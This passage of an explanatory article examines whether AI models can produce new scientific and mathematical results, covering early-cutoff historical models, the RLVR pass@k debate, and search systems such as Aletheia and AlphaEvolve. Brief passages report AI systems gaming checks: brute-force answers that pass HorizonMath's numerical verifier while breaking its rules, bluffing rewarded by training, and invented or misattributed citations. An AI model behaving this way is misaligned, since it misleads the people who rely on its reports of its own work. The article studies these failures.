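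Patel's premise is now out of date, at least for mathematics. Luong and Mirrokni describe how Gemini Deep Think used tools from unrelated branches of mathematics to make progress on two old problems about networks. One tool was Kirszbraun's theorem, which lets mathematicians extend a map from part of a space to the whole space without stretching distances. The unit distance proof is a much more important example. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, who worked on the orbit experiment, considers the proof a genuine conceptual advance because the model introduced small new abstractions and didn't just search by brute force. He adds that it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

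An example from history is even closer to Swanson's. The historian Mark Humphries gave GPT-6.2 Astra an unsigned 1808 sketchbook of a journey from Montreal to Fort William. IO+ reports that the model named a French aristocrat as the most likely artist and found that a 2014 doctoral dissertation cited a travel journal he had written. Humphries then confirmed the match from the handwriting and the descriptions of the route. Claude Fable 5.2 named the same man but didn't find the journal.

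The historian Benjamin Breen expects many more such results. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) says that groups of historians working with current models could make numerous advances, and that this wasn't true a year earlier. He limits this to problems that experts have already identified, where the sources are online and someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer.

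A person chose the problem in all of these cases. Models rarely notice a link without being asked, although the agent that found the ART repeats came close to doing so. The medical discoveries Patel had in mind also take longer to confirm than a proof or a sketchbook because, like Swanson's, they need a clinical trial.

### Is text enough?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end. He said that computing power was still growing but there was only one internet, and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. Earlier that year, Epoch AI had estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he expected models a hundred times larger to be better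 but not transformed, and a new "age of research" to begin in 2026.

Models can add to the limited supply of human text by writing their own training data, as long as something checks it. Research published in *Nature* in 2024 showed that when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's unchecked output, rare information disappears first and the text eventually degenerates. A verifier helps because it supplies information that the model lacked. If a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of 1,000, Lean can pick out the valid proof, and training on that proof makes similar ones more likely next time. *AI Daydreaming* similarly suggests that the best ideas from its background search could be used to train cheaper models. The limit on human text therefore matters least in mathematics and programming, where checks are fast, and more in biology, where they are slow.

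In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that human data can't contain discoveries people haven't made, so the most capable systems will learn mainly by acting and observing the results. Their main example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

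Silver and Sutton also warned that a system trained to imitate human reasoning inherits the mistakes of its time. A system trained on the reasoning of people 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits. Adam Mastroianni, quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*, makes the same point by imagining a computer in ancient Greece. Asked how to land on the moon, it would answer that the moon is a god. A system has to test its ideas against the world to escape such errors.

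That argument is convincing about where corrections come from, but experience depends more on text than the argument implies. A system that began by writing random symbols would almost never produce a valid proof, so it would almost never get a reward to learn from. AlphaProof started from the 100,000 human proofs, and people had also written the problems and the rules of the proof checker.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans raised a different objection in *Science* in March 2025, arguing that it is wrong to think of large models as intelligent agents. They compared the models to writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which are all ways for people to organize and use what other people know. On this view, a model, like a library, is not the kind of thing that can be a scientist.

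But technologies like these can produce things that no individual knew. A market price can reflect information scattered among thousands of traders, and Swanson found his hypothesis in the medical literature without a new experiment. The comparison is therefore compatible with much research by models, especially research that combines existing ideas. It fits less well when an agent tries a proof, finds that Lean rejects it and uses the error to find a better one, because that feedback wasn't in anything people had written.

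Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text is too narrow a source. He often compares models with small children. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes per second, the child has received about 115 trillion bytes of visual data, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, and how their actions would affect it, from video and other sensory data.

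Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, since each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before. People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still understand the world very well. The mathematical results of 2026 also show that a system can reach the research frontier in at least one field with little or no physical experience. LeCun's argument is stronger for laboratory work, where much of the skill is manual.

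In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind applies a similar argument to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He accepts that a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts that it could come up with the assumptions, because models learn by reducing errors and there were hardly any errors to reduce. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that the one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, for which astronomers had proposed a hidden planet called Vulcan. A system trained to fit the data would have done the same. Einstein instead imagined what a person in free fall would feel, and Zahavy thinks a machine would need a physically realistic simulation to make that kind of leap.

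Besides the data, a contradiction between two theories showed that something was wrong. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas special relativity, from 1905, allows nothing to travel faster than light. Anyone who read both theories could find the contradiction, and language models are fairly good at finding contradictions between texts. Noticing this one would have given a system that learned only from text a reason to look for a solution, though it would not have been enough to produce Einstein's.

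### Models with an early cutoff

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an experiment to settle such arguments. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a model only on what people knew up to 1911, then seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that could do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of test for scientific breakthroughs in general.

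Several teams have built models that could in principle take such a test. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared their model, TypewriterLM, with others on easy multiple-choice school science questions, on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Size (billions of parameters) | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 30.3% |
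| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% |

These models are far too weak to give Hassabis's test a fair trial. They know less partly because their text predates some of the science, but also because the text is scarce and full of errors. TypewriterLM's corpus has only 54 billion tokens, so the team trained the model on it about two and a half times. Nearly all of this text comes from scans of printed pages, and the software that transcribes them makes many mistakes. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which describes the largest of these models, reports that a model trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

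The independent researcher Michael Hla has come closest to running the test. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of experiments such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, as well as Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator. The model reportedly once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

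Levine and colleagues showed the language model talkie a few example programs in Python, a language that appeared about sixty years after its training cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. It solved a few very simple problems. In one, the examples included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a tiny step, but the model had no programs in its training text, so it must have generalized from the examples.

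Any success could be due to later knowledge that had leaked into the training text. A scanned book from 1890 may have a modern introduction, a library's catalog data or the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. Levine and colleagues found that the current version has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Leaks can also occur later in training. The talkie team used Claude to grade the model's conversation, and one version started answering in bulleted lists like a modern chatbot. Luo and colleagues restricted the answers in their conversational training to words from a historical source passage and a short list of common function words.

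Checking for leaks is difficult too. Teams usually measure a model's next-token loss, or how poorly it predicts text, on descriptions of events and look for a rise after the cutoff. TypewriterLM shows this rise and a modern model doesn't. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, found that the loss also rises in models of older text without that cutoff, including one whose training collection contained the test work. A rise is therefore weak evidence that a corpus is free of leaks.

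It would be much cheaper to use a modern model and keep it from using what it has already learned. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to pretend the year is 1911 doesn't reliably work. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, but a model may still recognize them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a small OpenAI model on pairs of rival explanations from the history of science, along with two invented pairs, and asked which explanation in each pair was the reinterpretation. The model was right 87% of the time when the names were visible and 48% when they were hidden, which is no better than chance. Even then, it was right every time about relativity, because the formula is recognizable whatever the symbols are called.

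A 1911 cutoff wouldn't test whether even a clean and capable model could make the leap that Zahavy considers impossible. Einstein published the idea behind his elevator thought experiment, that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable from the inside, in 1907, and the mathematics of curved spaces was older still. The model would still have to combine the two and find the right equations, which would be a spectacular achievement, but it would already have the main idea. To test the leap, the corpus would have to end before 1907. The question would also need careful wording, since asking for a theory of gravity that treats falling as weightlessness would reveal that idea.

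Swanson's hypothesis would be a more practical target. A team could train a model on medical papers up to 1985 and ask it to suggest treatments for a long list of diseases, including Raynaud's syndrome. The necessary facts would all be in the text, and later trials would show which of the model's suggestions worked.

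## Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning or only select what the model already had?

A base model can write many kinds of argument, sound and unsound, some far more often than others. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes arguments that pass a check more frequent. If that is all it does, pretraining determines what a model can find, and RLVR only reduces the number of attempts needed to find it. If RLVR can also produce arguments that the base model would practically never write, more RLVR training could take models further beyond the text they learned from.

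### How RLVR updates a model

In the example of the multiples of 7, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compared the reward for each attempt with the average of its group. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The full method also divides each difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, to get the attempt's "advantage":

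$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, $\theta$. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a simplified version of this adjustment, which amounts to:

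$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

$\Delta\theta$ is the change in $\theta$, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $G$ is the number of attempts. $x$ is the problem, $y_i$ is the full text of attempt $i$, and $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to that text. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the attempt more probable. Multiplying it by the advantage makes above-average attempts more probable and below-average ones less probable.

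With three correct attempts out of eight, as in that example, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts fails all eight in 99.2% of groups.

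In one experiment in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model had to apply chains of four operations to a piece of text, such as rotating it or shifting its letters. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. When the researchers first trained the model on composed examples, accuracy reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half the total training budget.

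### Measuring success over many attempts

Researchers usually test what a model can reach with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts solves a problem. To estimate it, they make $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the number of correct ones, $c$:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. With one correct attempt out of four, half of the possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Treating the observed success rate of 25% as exact would give 44%, and that method's estimates are too low on average.

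Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, with a chance of 0.1% per attempt. After training, it solves A 60% of the time and B never. Averaged over the two problems, the scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 700 | 50.4% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if you want one answer, but the base model is better if you can run thousands of attempts and have a checker to pick out the correct one, as mathematicians do with Lean.

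### The base models that caught up

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues found this crossing in real models when they compared openly available ones before and after RLVR, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. They also tested programming and problems that included pictures. The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts.

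The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

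After training, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a new problem on the first try, but it could solve about 43 fewer of the 821 new problems within 256 attempts. Most of the first-try improvement came in the first 150 steps, and most of the decline came later.

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems given enough attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. A sample of about 50 programming problems included one that only the trained model solved and four that only the base model solved.

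They concluded that RLVR had made the models more efficient without giving them new reasoning. They attribute this to pretraining. A language model could write an enormous number of things next, nearly all of them nonsense. Pretraining makes exploration possible by guiding the model towards sensible text, but it also keeps the model close to what it already tends to write.

By contrast, a Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger and stronger model (a method called distillation), stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts each had. So a model of that size could learn to solve more problems, but RLVR hadn't taught it to.

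### Were the base models guessing?

A high pass@k score can include lucky answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also sound, using a smaller DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, a published RLVR recipe. Under this stricter scoring, the trained model outperformed the original on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

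The trained model's advantage was clearest on the 2025 AIME, whose problems could not have been in either model's pretraining data. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the right answer, attempts with sound reasoning will have a positive advantage on average, and GRPO will make them more common. This tendency doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Late in their training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time. A substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning, which would be a serious weakness in a model meant to write proofs.

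Guessing can't explain all of Yue's results. The programming tasks showed the same crossing, and it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of software tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the base model could solve, and found at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases. The judge in Wen's study could make mistakes, although having it check each solution several times reduced the risk. Wen's result shows that pass@k overstates what base models can do on some benchmarks, but it doesn't show that guessing alone causes the crossing.

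### Longer training and lost problems

Another reply was that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too narrow a range of problems. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), an Nvidia project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. It used a penalty to keep the model close to a reference version of itself and periodically reset that reference so that training could continue. Its developers reported new reasoning patterns but, as Wen and colleagues note, also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

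Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested ProRL's models question by question, giving each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each one. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL, so they had little reason to understate its success. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model had never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Only nine of the 48 were in mathematics.

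The gains in reliability were still large. On a difficult puzzle about coloring networks, ProRL was right 96% of the time on a single attempt and the starting model 12%, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting the legs of a list of animals, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and ProRL 30%.

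Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in every model they tested, but the difference was sometimes small. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23 out of nearly 3,000, which could easily be chance. They also showed that training needn't reduce a model's range. They trained one version of a Qwen model with RLVR and another with supervised training on written solutions to the same problems. With 256 attempts on Minerva, the supervised version solved 67% of the questions, the starting model 63% and the RLVR version 55%.

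These comparisons depend on what it means for a base model to be able to solve a problem. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking it can already write every proof. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete the proof about 36% of the time without having learned any new step.

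In research, making a very rare solution common is as good as adding a new ability. At $300 per attempt, the limit in Epoch AI's Erdős trial, a proof that turns up once in a million attempts would cost about $300 million. A model couldn't learn the proof through RLVR on that problem, because it would almost never succeed. It would first have to get better at the steps by training on easier problems.

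### Building new skills from old ones

Combining steps can also be its own skill. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach it. If $f$ reverses a word and $g$ moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet, $f(g(\text{cat}))$ is "ubd". The team taught models individual functions like these but withheld the combinations. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning then helped the models combine functions in ways they hadn't seen, and the skill carried over to new settings.

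In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models learned two mathematical skills separately, often with more than 69% accuracy on each, but generally failed when a problem needed both. What the models practiced may explain this failure. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Accuracy on chains of three problems then rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills was not enough to teach a model to combine them.

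In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game where a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RLVR, the model produced solutions with structures that were absent from its training. Some structures remained much harder than others, even when they had the same number of layers.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, interpret such results more cautiously and treat combining skills as a case of improving an existing strategy. They taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way. After RLVR on harder puzzles, the version that knew both methods reached at least 95% accuracy, mainly because it learned which method suited which puzzle. The versions that knew only one method stalled at about 60%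 and 50%, and none of the versions invented a new method.

The dispute is partly about words, because both teams agree that a model can learn to solve longer problems than before. Skill at combining known steps would be enough for much research, since most research is what Boden calls exploration. But *OMEGA* also tested for entirely new strategies, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar failure in programming, where models could combine learned programs but scored near zero when a problem needed a qualitatively different solution.

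### Why variety shrinks

A model can become unable to solve problems it used to solve because RLVR reduces the variety of its outputs. Suppose it uses two approaches to a problem, one that works 60% of the time and another that works 40%. The weaker approach scores below average, so training makes it rarer. Once the model rarely uses it, training has few chances to reinforce it. If that approach was the only one that worked on some other problem, the model may no longer solve that problem.

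Researchers measure variety by entropy:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log_2\pi(y\mid x)$$

The sum runs over everything the model might write in response to $x$. Four equally likely responses give an entropy of 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes how entropy often drops early in training and keeps falling towards zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. The paper attributes this to updates that reduce entropy outweighing those that increase it, and proposes a method to balance them.

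A simpler remedy is to add a reward for entropy. *PAEC* (2026) explains that this works poorly on long solutions because a language model chooses among a huge number of tokens, and encouraging variety everywhere makes nonsensical ones more likely. *PAEC* applies the reward only at points where the choice of token is likely to affect the rest of the argument. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends letting the model settle on an answer to easy problems and preserving variety on those it can only just solve.

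More attempts per problem during training may also help. Yue and colleagues increased the number from 8 to 32 and saw a slight improvement in pass@k, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They also made the trained model choose tokens more randomly until its entropy matched the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts, so low entropy was only part of the cause.

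Wu and colleagues found that entropy per token, the usual measure, can be misleading. With training, ProRL's average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model became less certain of its next word, but its attempts agreed more often on the answer. Agreement is desirable when the model has found the one correct answer to a question. On an open problem, where most approaches fail, it may mean that thousands of attempts repeat the same mistake.

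### Tests from 2026

More recent experiments suggest that RLVR does both. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including some from a separate benchmark, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the gain was not visible in the overall score. When the researchers limited the updates to problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts of a group, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Presumably the model occasionally solved some of those problems later, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight failures.

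This is the best evidence here that the losses come from how people run RLVR rather than from the method itself. It suggests that training should move on from problems the model already solves.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) offers evidence for selection. Its method shifts probability from a model's less likely responses to its more likely ones, without using any correct answers. For example, if a model gives two responses probabilities of 60% and 40%, squaring and rescaling them gives about 69% and 31%. The method alone matched RLVR's accuracy on a single attempt. Applying it after RLVR added eight or nine points, so RLVR had not achieved all the improvement available from selection alone.

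*LUMOS* (2026) compared RLVR with supervised training and found that RLVR's advantage was much smaller at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The paper suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in small models but mostly reduces the number of attempts larger ones need. The smaller advantage is only indirect evidence for this, because it doesn't show what the base model could do with many attempts.

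None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and the main comparisons in the dispute used small models from 2025. The leading models of late 2026 have had far more training of every kind, so a limit found in the small models may not apply to them.

### Which stage of training produced the new theorems?

The mathematical results of late 2026 show that models trained with reinforcement learning can produce useful results that were not already in the human record. They don't show which stage of training made this possible, because the developers haven't published the base models or the full details of training.

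The limited evidence is mixed. OpenAI's model solved two more First Proof problems as its training continued that week, which could mean that training extended its abilities, but staff also helped it. A later version of Deep Think matched its predecessor's Olympiad scores with about a hundredth of the computation, which looks more like greater efficiency than new ability.

In Epoch AI's trial, GPT-6 Astra solved two Erdős problems every time and failed in 172 attempts at 56 others. This resembles the trained model in the example, which reliably solves one problem and never solves the other. But the same pattern would appear if the two problems were much easier for models than the rest. Only a comparison with Astra's base model, on the same problems and with the same budget, could show whether training caused the pattern.

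The developer would have to do some extra training first, because a base model that has only learned to continue text can't reliably use tools or follow instructions. Even then, the comparison might underestimate what reinforcement learning contributes. If the base model's training text included verified proofs written by an earlier reasoning model, some of the ability credited to pretraining would have come from that earlier model's reinforcement learning.

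## How do models search for something nobody has written down?

Even a reasoning-trained model usually fails on a single attempt at an open problem. Systems that find new results therefore make many attempts and use the outcome of each to choose the next. They propose candidates, test them, keep and vary the promising ones, and repeat.

A model needs enough knowledge to propose sensible candidates, which it gets from training. The system must also keep candidates other than the best so far, because the best one may not lead to further improvement. Each variation should change enough to reach something new while preserving what worked. But the verifier usually limits the search, since it must be reliable and take little time or compute to run.

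Testing speed matters because one search may need tens of thousands of tests. One of the systems described below, for example, runs 50 rounds of 512 candidates. A computer can often score a round in minutes. If each round instead took three weeks in a laboratory, the search would take almost three years, even if the laboratory could test all 512 candidates at once.

The verifier's reliability matters because a long search gives it many chances to make a mistake. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is correct and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the others. Then 10,000 candidates yield one correct answer and about 100 wrong ones that the system can't tell apart from it. If the system builds on whatever the verifier accepts, it will also drift towards the kinds of candidates that the verifier wrongly accepts.

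A verifier that gives a graded score also helps. Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof, but a program that times another program can show that a failed attempt came closer than the last one.

### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

Some open problems have an almost ideal verifier. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10-by-10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every ordered pair of symbols exactly once. Nobody knows whether three of these squares can all be orthogonal to one another, but a computer could check a proposed trio almost instantly.

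*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 problems of this sort in a benchmark called HorizonMath. People have already solved ten of them, which serve as a comparison. Each problem requires an exact formula for a number known only approximately, a construction that beats the best published one, or an object that nobody has found.

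One problem asks for the exact value of an integral that is about 1.77425. The prompt gives only a few digits, so that a model can't simply fit a formula to the number, while the verifier compares the answer with up to 20. GPT-5.4 Pro found

$$\frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}}+\frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

where $\Gamma$ is a function that extends factorials to fractions. Agreement to 20 digits isn't a proof, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the formula were wrong.

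The best of the nine systems tested, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved 13 problems. Seven were among the ten that people had already solved, and the other six gave new results. Specialists checked all six, which include a better bound in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, an earlier version of the paper, reported three new results and scores near 0% for most models. The later version doesn't include GPT-6 Astra. Each model had only one attempt at almost every problem, so the scores mainly measure how well models propose answers. A search with many attempts could do better.

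The benchmark also shows that a model can easily pass a numerical check without discovering anything. When asked for a formula, it could write a program that calculates the integral to 20 digits by brute force. Wang and colleagues use a language model to reject such answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, solved ten problems. Another 50 of its answers passed the numerical check but broke the rules. The language model that enforces the rules can make mistakes, so the specialists' review was necessary.

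Even a perfect verifier can't show that the object a system is looking for doesn't exist. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a task to find an object is unsolvable if there is no such object. If three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 10 are impossible, a search for them will never succeed, and only a proof could settle the question.

### Generate, verify and revise

Most mathematical problems call for an argument rather than an object, and no simple program can score an argument written in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's Aletheia therefore uses a language model as the verifier. A Generator writes a solution and a Verifier checks it for errors. If the Verifier finds any, a Reviser repairs the solution and sends it back. The loop ends when the Verifier approves the solution or the agent reaches a preset limit.

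Feng and colleagues found that a model often detects a flaw it missed while writing a solution when it is given the finished solution without the chain of thought. They suggest this may happen because training rewards the model for bluffing when it can't solve a problem, or because a long chain of thought makes a wrong conclusion seem better supported than it is.

The loop uses some test-time compute to criticize and repair answers, rather than to think for longer before answering. On 30 Olympiad-style problems, Aletheia scored 93%, higher than Deep Think scored with the same base model at any level of compute. On doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions, but more than 82% of those answers were right. Mathematicians have little time to check machine-written proofs, so an agent that reports failure is more useful to them than one that always answers.

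Feng and colleagues also gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. It solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. The comparison favors Aletheia, because it leaves out any problems that Deep Think could solve and Aletheia couldn't.

Aletheia's new results mostly combine known techniques, as its eigenweights paper did. In another project, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo wanted to extend an inequality about networks to a model of two kinds of gas molecules. Aletheia supplied the overall plan, including a construction called dual sets, and the two mathematicians turned it into a rigorous proof. In early 2026, Feng and colleagues attributed Aletheia's successes to clever technical manipulation and very broad knowledge rather than what mathematicians would call genuine creativity.

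This method is weak because the Verifier has many of the same blind spots as the Generator. Most of the Erdős answers it approved were fundamentally flawed. Citations are a particular problem. Without web access, a model supported one proof with a paper that didn't exist. After training in web search, it rarely invented papers, but it cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a theorem that isn't in it. The second kind of error is harder to catch because someone has to read the paper.

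### Evolving programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, avoids weak verifiers by asking the model for a program that a computer can run and score. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. In the card game Set, each card has four features, each with three possible values, and players look for three cards that are all the same or all different on each feature. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such trio. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be when the cards have more features.

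With eight features there are 6,561 possible cards. The researchers wrote a program that takes the cards in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a trio. The model only had to write the function that sets the priorities, starting from one that treats every card alike:

```python
def priority(card):
    return 0
```

If the program breaks ties in numerical order, this function produces a cap set of 256 cards. FunSearch then repeatedly took some of its better functions, put them in a prompt and asked the model for an improved version. It ran each new function, counted the cards in the resulting set and stored the valid functions with their scores. It kept several separate populations of functions so that one early success wouldn't crowd out everything else.

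The final function sets a card's priority by the number and position of its zeros and by whether certain pairs of values match. It produces a cap set of 512 cards; the largest previously known had 496. Because the answer was a short program, the researchers could study it and work out the pattern behind the new set.

AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same method to longer programs. Wang and colleagues report that it found faster ways to multiply matrices of complex numbers. Mathematicians including Terence Tao later applied it to 67 problems. It matched the best known construction on most of them and improved on it in several.

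One of its improvements concerns the first autocorrelation inequality. Take a function $f$ that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from $-1/4$ to $1/4$. Its autoconvolution,

$$(f*f)(t)=\int f(x)\,f(t-x)\,dx,$$

measures how much weight $f$ gives to pairs of points that add up to $t$. The problem is to make the highest value of $f*f$ as small as possible compared with $\left(\int f\right)^2$. A function that is constant on the interval gives a ratio of 2, which proves that the best possible ratio is at most 2. Any function with a lower ratio proves a better bound.

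If $f$ is a step function with steps of equal width, its autoconvolution is piecewise linear, so its maximum must occur at one of a known list of points. Checking all of them gives the search an exact verifier that takes little compute. If the checker skipped some of these points, the search could easily exploit it by finding a function that peaks at a skipped point.

The table gives bounds for this problem and for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which asks how evenly one can spread the differences between two halves of a list of whole numbers. Lower is better in both columns. The figures come from Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, who developed the system in the last row (*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, 2026).

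| Method | Autocorrelation | Minimum overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 1.50973 | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 1.50530 | 0.380924 |
| AlphaEvolve, about six months later | 1.50317 | 0.380924 |
| OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve | 1.50719 | 0.380965 |
| Best of 25,600 independent attempts | 1.51004 | 0.380906 |
| TTT-Discover | 1.50287 | 0.380876 |

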